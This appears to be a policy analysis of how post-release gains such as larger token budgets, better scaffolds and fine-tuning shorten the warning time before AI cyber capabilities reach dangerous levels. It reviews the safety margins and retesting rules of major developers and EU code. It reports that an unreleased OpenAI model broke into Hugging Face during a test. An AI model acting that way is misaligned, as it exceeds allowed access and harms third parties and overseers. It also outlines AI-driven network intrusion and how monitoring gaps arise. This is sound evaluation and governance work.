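According to AISI's companion post, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, it lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Horizons were therefore six or seven times as long with 20 times the tokens. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

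AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task with the time a person needs, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. It found a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. In its rough examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. These examples fit better if the exponent describes how human time grows with tokens. If so, agents with twenty times the tokens should be able to complete tasks 8 to 20 times as long. The measured rise in horizons is a little lower, which is plausible because a horizon requires reliable success, while the power law uses only the successful attempt with the fewest tokens.

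The 14-hour figure is the weakest of these numbers. It is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes an expert 12 hours according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Experts timed just over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons.

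The frontier figure of 2 hours is also hard to reconcile with the May post, in which Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. The 2-hour figure probably comes from the trend line that AISI fits through successive leading models, which would smooth out a sudden jump.

AISI estimates the horizon at each budget by counting a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within that budget. This is another problem, because an agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens might work differently from one that expects 50 million. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, notes that agents should ideally know their budget and that nobody knows how large this effect is.

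Researchers outside AISI have found similar results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, with ten professional security experts. At 2 million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of the same research, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran its failures with 10 million tokens. This rate of increase is similar to AISI's, but rerunning only the failures also gives the model a second chance, so the larger budget can't account for the whole gain.

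### A 32-step attack and what it costs

The Last Ones is the closest of the seven tests to a real intrusion. The agent starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering programs. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

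No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, although with ten attempts each the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

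The network has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a run of 100 million tokens would give security staff more time to detect the agent and more suspicious activity to notice than a shorter run would. The exercise shows what a large budget can do against a weakly protected company, but it does not show how much that budget helps against a well-protected one.

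Large token budgets cost attackers little. In the March work with Irregular, an attempt of up to 50 million tokens cost about \$10 on average and never more than \$60. Irregular's own exercises cost from under \$1 to nearly \$100 an attempt. A full test costs more than an attack, which needs only one target. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks come to about \$3,550 at \$10 each, and a tester has to repeat that for every model.

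Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total spent divided by the number of successes. If an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at \$10 each, a success costs \$50. The cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for any success, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. *Beyond Success Rate* argues for measuring security agents' ability at a fixed cost, since a company's security staff have a limited budget. That suits defenders choosing a product, but a safety tester also needs to know what a determined attacker could achieve by spending more.

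Open-weight models make such budgets even cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts a 100-million-token run on the simulated networks at about \$85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, \$46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest of these, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a larger budget may not get it past a step it can't do. But falling prices will let attackers afford longer runs of the same model.

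### Checking outside the laboratory

McFadyen and colleagues reused older AISI data for their cyber results. The models in those tests always learned whether they had succeeded, so there are no results without feedback to compare against. Such feedback is realistic in a contest but less so in a long intrusion, where agents in the Canadian tests sometimes misjudged their own steps. The large gains in hacking may therefore be smaller in attacks where the agent has to judge its own progress.

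Software results also vary. METR saw little change when it quadrupled the token budget in its Claude Code test, and AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the gains in cyber may not extend to all software work. Results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest the same. But software gains were large between 1 and 10 million tokens, so this caveat applies only to testers whose budgets are already large.

The study includes no test of persuasion or of help with biological weapons. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam are the nearest to biology, and both test written answers without tools. If AISI's explanation is right, extra tokens should help with designing a DNA sequence that software can check, and help much less with slow laboratory work. A model trying to persuade someone gets a reply within seconds but can't measure how far the listener's opinion has moved, so more tokens per conversation might help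 little without a good way to predict the effect.

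## How later gains shorten the warning interval

Larger token budgets gave hacking agents longer time horizons. The horizon of the leading models has been doubling every few months, so a tester can convert such a gain into months of progress and estimate how long models will take to reach a dangerous level. A gain that comes after the test immediately shortens the time left.

### Counting in doublings

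Let *H* be the horizon a test measures, *H\** the horizon at which the ability becomes dangerous, and *H′* the horizon the same model reaches after a later gain. If *T* is the doubling time in months, the warning interval *W* is

$$W = (D - G) \times T, \qquad D = \log_2\frac{H^*}{H}, \qquad G = \log_2\frac{H'}{H}$$

*D* is the distance to the threshold and *G* is the gain, both counted in doublings. Suppose a test finds a horizon of one hour, the dangerous level is four hours, and the horizon doubles every six months. Then *D* is two doublings, or 12 months. If a better scaffold then doubles the horizon of an already released model, *G* is one doubling, and one doubling, or six months, remains.

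Most of the doublings come from new models, so the interval describes the leading models as a group. The formula assumes that the next model would gain about as much as the current one.

Subtracting *G* from *D* cancels the measured horizon *H* and leaves log₂(*H\**/*H′*), so the time left depends only on the threshold and on what the model can do after the gain. The original test result affects only the size of the error in the tester's estimate, and that error is *G* × *T* months.

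### A 16-hour threshold in cyber

In its work on token budgets, AISI put the frontier's 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task. A hypothetical threshold of 16 hours would be three doublings away. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated for cyber in February 2026, the warning interval would be about 14 months.

With 50 million tokens per task, the estimated horizon rises from 2 hours to 14 hours. This increase accounts for log₂(14/2), or 2.8, of the three doublings. The remaining 0.2 would take about one month, so raising the token budget alone shortens the warning by 13 months.

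Only the threshold is invented, but the other numbers are uncertain too. Both horizons are rough, and 14 hours is longer than any task in AISI's suite. If the true figure were 10 hours, about three months would remain, and if it were 20 hours, none would. The doubling time comes from a few models, and leaving out any one of them moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts the first answer between 12 and 15 months. The formula also assumes that progress continues at the same rate, and AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

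The number of months that later gains remove from the warning interval is more certain than the number that remain. Even if the larger budget raised the horizon only from 2 hours to 10, that would be 2.3 doublings, or 11 months. Two other measured gains are similar. One recent model in AISI's tests went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is 2.6 doublings, or 12 months. Lyptus Research found an increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, partly because of second attempts. That is 1.8 doublings, or 10 months at Lyptus's own doubling time of 5.7 months, as reported by The Decoder.

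Weaker models may gain nothing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely raised the Cybench success rate of one model, called Model E, even though it had hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. For a model like that, *G* is close to zero, and the original estimate of the interval would not change.

### Keeping the budget the same throughout

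The one-month estimate combines a horizon measured at 50 million tokens with a doubling time measured at 2.5 million. AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6).

| Horizon used | Doubling time used | Doublings left | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 4.7 months (2.5 million) | 3.0 | 14 months |
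| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 4.7 months (2.5 million) | 0.2 | 0.9 months |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 2.9 months (50 million) | 0.2 | 0.6 months |
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 2.9 months (50 million) | 3.0 | 9 months |

The first and third rows each give the time until an attacker with a fixed token budget reaches the threshold. The budget is 2.5 million tokens per task in the first row and 50 million in the third. The nine months in the last row apply to neither attacker.

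Mixing budgets makes little difference in the second row because so little distance to the threshold is left. If the threshold were 112 hours, three doublings beyond 14 hours, mixing budgets would lengthen the interval from 9 months to 14 months.

The 2.9-month doubling time is approximate because the 4.7-month figure covers models since late 2024, while the 60% comparison covers only one year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the spring of 2026, were well above the 4.7-month trend. If the doubling time at the small budget was already shorter than 4.7 months over the past year, the doubling time at the large budget is shorter than 2.9 months.

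If both trends continue, the ratio between them will double about every eight months. A correction for token budgets that was right in summer 2026 would then be too small by the following spring.

### Doubling times since May 2026

Estimates of the doubling time vary with the type of work, the period and the required success rate. The last column shows how long three doublings would take under each estimate.

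| Estimate | Work | Success rate | Doubling time | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 24 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months | 17 months |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| AISI's reading of METR's data, models since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 13 months |

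AISI's own estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months. That cut the estimated time to cover the same distance by 10 months, even though the model under test had not changed. Including Mythos Preview lowers the software figure slightly, to 4 months.

AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no newer doubling time, and its tasks had become too easy to support one. Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks, and AISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time at the same small budget. The worked example therefore describes the leading models of mid-2026. By its arithmetic, the leading models have since passed 16 hours.

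The newest cyber evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

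In this case, the warning interval was much shorter than experts expected. The result doesn't include a horizon, so it can't be used to update the doubling time, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as seeing "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 50 million tokens, generous by the standards of early 2026, would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. AISI said that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, so these models may improve further.

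The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. It had no security staff responding to alarms, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than intended.

METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November, also suggests faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If growth in cyber horizons had sped up as much, the 14 months would fall to about seven.

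That step is hard to justify. The index covers general ability at one company, and METR warned that it favours tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. AISI's 4.7-month figure already includes some models released after October 2025. Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic's public record partly reflects a company catching up with its rivals.

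### Persuasion in months of training compute

There is no time horizon for persuasion, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments allow a conversion through training compute. If developers multiply their training compute by *g* every year, a method worth a factor of *C′/C* in compute is worth

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\log (C'/C)}{\log g}$$

With the reward model, *C′/C* was about 29 for open-weight models and about 2.5 for commercial models. Assuming compute grows fivefold a year, getting the same improvement by waiting for larger models would take about 25 months and 7 months, respectively.

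These are months lost from the warning interval, like *G* × *T* in the cyber example. How many months remain is unknown because the experiments provide no threshold for dangerous persuasion.

Small changes in the assumptions shift the answers a lot. The last row uses the slope for models more like the ones the reward model helped, instead of the slope for all models combined.

| Calculation | Open-weight models | Commercial models |
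|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 3-fold a year | 37 months | 10 months |
| Compute grows 5-fold a year | 25 months | 7 months |
| Compute grows 10-fold a year | 18 months | 5 months |
| 5-fold a year, slope from similar models | 22 months | 34 months |

The last row reverses the order, so the data can't even settle which group of models loses more time.

OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more persuasive by an amount equivalent to about 160 times the compute. The formula converts that to 38 months of growth, but OpenAI achieved it in about seven, with no increase in estimated training compute. The models tested in 2026 seemed no more persuasive than those of 2025. Persuasion does not appear to follow compute closely enough for the estimates of 25 and 7 months to be more than a rough ranking, and perhaps not even that.

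### Why autonomy and biology resist the conversion

METR's time horizon has the right unit for autonomy, but none of the three inputs is good enough. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Uncertainty is already large below 16 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range is 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months at the software doubling time of 4.2 months.

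The gain is also hard to estimate. METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and commercial ones, so the best estimate of *G* in those tests is near zero. METR doubted that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex would more than double the time horizon, which would limit that gain to about four months. The larger gaps on GAIA, CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 are differences in score, with no corresponding measure of human time.

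UK AISI's trends report offers a rough proxy, comparing the best models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers on SWE-bench. Historically, a new model in the minimal scaffold performed worse than the best agent built on the previous generation, so a good scaffold improved performance more than one generation of model progress did. The gap was largest in late 2024 and had narrowed by late 2025, which is consistent with METR's later null results. But model generations vary in length, and fixing software bugs is very different from replicating on stolen servers.

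The threshold is also missing, because METR's definitions of automated AI research and rogue replication don't come with a number of hours.

Hours on a benchmark may not match hours of ordinary work. Naam uses company data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so switching from benchmark hours to real ones would add about 21 months to the interval, and more if real-world ability is growing as slowly as Naam argues. His figures include an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google published data for only one period.

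Biology studies report success ratios or scores relative to experts, but no doubling time. The laboratory trial with 153 novices estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, but it ran once, with models from mid-2025. Estimating a rate of progress would require repeating the trial with newer models.

Written test scores cover several years of models. On UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, models went from 40% below the expert baseline in 2022 to 60% above it in 2025. If the threshold were matching experts on those questions, the warning interval would have ended in early 2024. Yet in the summer of 2025, more than nine in ten novices with AI still failed to complete the core laboratory tasks. These scores can therefore date when models matched experts on written questions, but not when AI enables novices to do the laboratory work.

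### When the interval is already zero

If the gain is at least as large as the distance to the threshold, there is no warning. Suppose the cyber threshold were 12 hours instead of 16. The distance from 2 hours would be 2.6 doublings, and a tester using 2.5 million tokens would report about 12 months of warning. But the larger budget adds 2.8 doublings, so the model would already have been over the threshold on the day of its release, and any customer willing to pay for a long run could have used the ability.

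A gain that arrives after the test can end the warning interval on the day it arrives. Suppose that nobody could run 50 million tokens per task until five months after the test. By then, newer models would have covered about one of the three doublings, and the larger token budget would supply more than the other two, so the warning would last five months. For tools that nobody has built yet, the interval therefore depends on when the tools appear, which evaluators can't estimate from a pre-release test.

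The warning interval can close without any visible sign. An attacker may raise a limit in a configuration file, a provider may cut its prices, or someone may publish a better scaffold, while the model's name and published score stay the same. Developers also update models without renaming them. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that later iterations of the same model can change AISI's estimate of the frontier. The first sign could be an attack, and investigators might not be able to tell which change made it possible.

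### Who can use the gain, and when

Anyone with a paid account can immediately raise a closed model's token budget or change its scaffold, within the provider's limits. The cost is modest, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy at \$168, down from \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran both models with their cyber safeguards off, so customers using the public versions would also have to get past those safeguards.

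Lack of skill is less of a barrier than it was. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which novices and technical users struggled with the harder contest tasks, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. RAND reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve all of those tasks with ready-made agents such as Claude Code. Newer models and the agent software both contributed, so not all of the improvement counts as a post-release gain. RAND also notes that such tests don't measure how much AI helps defenders.

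Fine-tuning becomes available later, because attackers who want full control must wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated that wait at 4 to 7 months for cyber, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Lyptus Research's figure is 5.7 months. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like the best closed models of February on short hacking tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks.

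*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The study does not estimate the lag in months, but Opus 4.6, released about five months before Kimi K3, averaged 16 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a benchmark of attacks on Chrome's code engine, those models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The 4-to-7-month estimate may therefore not hold for the jump that began with Mythos Preview, and AISI cautioned against assuming that it would.

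For an attacker who needs the weights, the lag *L* is added to the interval, and any further gain from fine-tuning, *F*, counts against it:

$$W_{\text{open}} = (D - G - F) \times T + L$$

In the 16-hour example, with a 4.7-month doubling time and no gain from fine-tuning, the interval is 5 to 8 months instead of one. If fine-tuning added one doubling, it would shorten the interval by 4.7 months, more than the shorter estimate of the lag. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, the cyber gain was too small to distinguish from noise, so fine-tuning may add less than a full doubling to a model that its developer has already trained heavily as an agent.

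Open-weight models are also cheaper to run for long periods. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at \$12.50 for Opus and \$0.28 for DeepSeek. An attacker could give DeepSeek's model 20 times as many tokens and still pay less than half as much. AISI measured the lag only in cyber and warned against applying it to other abilities, so the lag can't fill the gap in the biology or persuasion figures.

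## Safety margins and repeat testing after release

A later gain can use up the whole warning interval, as the larger token budget nearly did in the cyber example. Developers can prepare by strengthening safeguards while the model still tests below the dangerous level, which leaves a margin for later gains. They can also retest the model on a schedule or after a change, such as a new tool.

METR's 2024 example evaluation protocol advised developers to add a safety margin for improvements they might make to a model before its next test, and for improvements by outsiders, who might steal the weights. Davidson and colleagues had proposed such a margin a few months earlier. They also advised testing with the best enhancements available, so that the margin has to cover less further improvement.

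More frequent testing allows a smaller margin, because fewer gains can accumulate between tests. Frequent testing doesn't help with abilities that testers missed, unless they also improve their methods.

### How large a margin

Davidson and colleagues suggest building in a margin by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a warning threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded once in ten tries on five tasks out of ten, and never on the other five, would have reached the threshold with an average success rate of 5%. This rule covers much of the gain from repeated attempts, since a 10% chance per attempt becomes 72% over 12 independent attempts.

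Anthropic also used a buffer of six times the effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would last about 10 months. Effective compute would grow 1.7-fold between tests held every three months, leaving a 3.5-fold margin, and threefold between tests held every six months, leaving a twofold margin.

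The compute-equivalent gain is measured in nearly the same unit as the buffer, so it gives a rough check on whether six was enough. Many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 20, so just one of these could have used up the buffer on some tasks. The combined gain from several techniques should be less than the product of their separate gains, but nobody knows where it levels off. Davidson and colleagues wanted research on that ceiling and on how fast the best gains grow, because both would help in choosing a buffer.

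A margin for cyber can use time horizons instead. In the 16-hour example, the larger token budget made the horizon seven times as long, so an alarm based on the small budget should go off at about 2.3 hours. A tester who used the larger budget from the start wouldn't need that correction and could reserve the margin for gains that can't be measured yet.

A developer that leaves a safety margin may also restrict a model that would never have been dangerous, and legitimate researchers then lose access. OpenAI accepted that risk when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence.

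### What Anthropic dropped

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. It promised instead to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further research would improve the model. It said the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's experience with its first policy supports that explanation. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and some tests left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers. One round finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

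The new trigger was "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had promised only to check routinely whether the trigger had been met, and asked for a full assessment at least every six months. Anthropic's policy page called the risk of substantial under-elicitation from the missed techniques low, but an Anthropic employee who replied to the post wrote that under-elicitation had been significant. The employee added that the models were too far from the thresholds for better elicitation to have taken them across.

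That defence gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but the assessment was more subjective than Anthropic would have liked.

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, sets no buffer and has no rule on scaffolds, tools or fine-tuning in tests. It requires a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" on all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For internal models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

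Anthropic has dropped the old trigger's explicit reference to post-training enhancements. Its schedule is still at least as frequent as before, but it doesn't promise to rerun its tests on older models with the newest tools for each report. A report can also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a gain that arrives just after one report's cutoff could go about seven months without a public analysis.

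The consequences of a bad result have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomes the reports and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also notes that the reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

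### OpenAI's framework and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says testers should use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They should also fine-tune the model where attackers will be able to do so, as when OpenAI releases the weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. OpenAI combines cheap automated tests with less frequent "Deep Dives".

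OpenAI must also reconsider a model when it significantly changes the model's deployment, for example by allowing customers to fine-tune it or by adding major features. This can catch gains that occur without a change to the weights. However, the framework sets no numerical safety margin and no fixed date for retesting a model whose deployment stays the same.

OpenAI later dropped two commitments from the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. One was to test models whenever effective compute more than doubled. The other was to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the weights.

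In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. It had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cyber, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. It appears not to have published the new framework by mid-November, though it has described parts of its new practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

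Those reviews all come before release, so they do little to address what customers build afterwards. However, OpenAI does count tools when it judges whether a model meets a threshold. Its *Path to Astra* explains that Astra meets the Critical level because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

### Google DeepMind and the EU code

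In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In February 2025, it replaced those numbers with regular testing. Its testers set an alert threshold far enough below the dangerous level that it should warn them if a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. They also try to give the model suitable scaffolding, so that the tested system is close to what people will build with it. Google DeepMind can lower the alert threshold or test more often if progress speeds up, which in principle lets it adjust the margin as the evidence changes. But the framework doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

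The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about later gains. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for improvements after the assessment and for abilities that the tests failed to elicit. Signatories must also update their report on a model if its abilities change materially, for example through further training, access to more tools or more computing power at run time. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

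The code leaves the size of the margin to each company, so much depends on what companies write in their own documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary for the code and presents it as a companion to its Preparedness Framework.

### One margin for every domain

None of the four texts gives a different numerical margin for each domain. The EU code comes closest because it requires a margin appropriate to each risk, and it covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

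The companies differ more in the domains they cover than in their margins. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cyber and AI self-improvement. It handles persuasion outside its framework, through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI was still researching long-range autonomy and self-replication, and developing threat models and tests for them. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

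So persuasion has a capability threshold at only one of the three companies. Even if all three used the same thresholds, a single safety margin would not suit every risk domain. A sevenfold margin on the horizon would suit the cyber example but would be meaningless for a laboratory success rate.

### Which triggers would notice

A trigger based on training compute won't be set off by a better scaffold, because building one involves no training. Davidson and colleagues similarly argued that enhancements use so little compute that a system for spotting large training runs, as laws regulating those runs would need, would miss them. The table applies four kinds of trigger to some of the changes described in earlier sections.

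| Change | Fourfold training compute | Release of a more capable model | Test every 3–6 months | Change in tools or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains a much larger model | Yes | Yes | By the next date | Yes |
| The developer adds a browser to an old model | No | Unclear | By the next date | Yes |
| A customer writes a better scaffold | No | No | Only if testers try it | Only if the developer learns of it |
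| Falling prices allow much longer runs | No | No | Only if testers raise the budget | Only if the developer counts it as a change |
| Someone fine-tunes downloaded weights | No | No | Only if testers do the same | Only if the developer learns of it |

A fixed schedule is the only trigger for retesting that doesn't depend on somebody noticing a change, but it works only if testers update their methods each time. Running the same test with the same scaffold and budget on unchanged weights would give roughly the same score, and the developer might take that as evidence that nothing had changed.

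A better scheme would also include retesting triggers based on public information. For example, a developer could retest when a published scaffold beats its own by a set amount on a shared benchmark, or when the price of a long run halves. Neither signal is hard to observe, but none of the four texts includes such a trigger.

### Fine-tuning the model before release

The strongest reason to fine-tune a model for dangerous tasks before release is that an attacker may do it afterwards. Prompting alone may not reveal abilities that further training can bring out. For example, in METR's tests, raw GPT-4 did far worse than the version OpenAI had post-trained, and the released gpt-oss refused biology questions that it could answer after OpenAI fine-tuned it.

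The reply is that this takes money, specialist data and time. A developer would have to repeat the work for each domain and each important model. Staff who spend months on one model have less time to test the next. Anthropic's decision to lengthen its test interval shows that even ordinary elicitation is hard to fit into the schedule.

Training a model to stop refusing takes modest work and has a large effect on test results, so a developer should do it every time it tests a model. The specialist training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss added little in biology or cyber, so a developer could reasonably do that part less often, perhaps once per generation of models, and use the measured gain as a margin for similar models. This would be risky if gains vary a lot between models. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, and outside groups have reported bigger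 cyber gains than OpenAI did.

Developers should fine-tune a model when they test it, because this covers the methods attackers already have. But no test can include tools that nobody has invented, so developers also need a safety margin and a date for the next test.

The case for safety margins is much stronger for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the weights after release. OpenAI's framework makes this distinction by tying fine-tuning tests to the access the company plans to give.

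### Reporting a curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how scores rise with token budgets and recommended reporting ability as a curve over computing power instead of as one score at one budget. Readers could then see what an attacker with a larger budget would get from the same model, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

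The Institute's cyber horizon estimates, for example, are 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. If the horizon follows a power law through both estimates, the exponent is log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65, and the horizon reaches 8 hours at about 21 million tokens and 16 hours at about 61 million. A regulator with a 16-hour threshold could then ask who can afford 61 million tokens per task, which is easier to answer than how large a margin to add to a 2-hour score.

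A curve based on two points is only an illustration, and extending it far is unreliable. At 500 million tokens it would give 62 hours, about five times the longest task in the Institute's suite. The curve also assumes that the scaffold and weights stay the same. A regulator could use it to predict the effect of falling prices, but a new tool or further training could raise the whole curve.

### What a developer can still do

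The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after release, so it can respond to a gain that its tests missed. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the developer analyse the model's inputs and outputs, switch off risky features and limit how often a customer can send requests. They think good monitoring could reduce the need for both large buffers and exhaustive testing.

Anthropic's October 2024 plan for stronger safeguards had four layers:

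- Access controls match the safeguards to the customer, with extra checks on those who need looser ones.
- Classifiers screen requests and answers as they happen.
- Slower monitoring uses a small, cheap model to scan conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- A rapid-response process looks for new ways around the safeguards and patches them.

Monitoring can require substantial extra computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system checks every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses about 20% extra computing. OpenAI has applied it whenever Astra uses tools since 7 August 2026. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its leading models in most internal and external settings.

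OpenAI was not running the monitoring system on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do. If a developer monitors only the models it considers dangerous, a model it underestimates in testing may also go unmonitored. Monitoring every capable model, whatever its test scores, avoids this but costs more.

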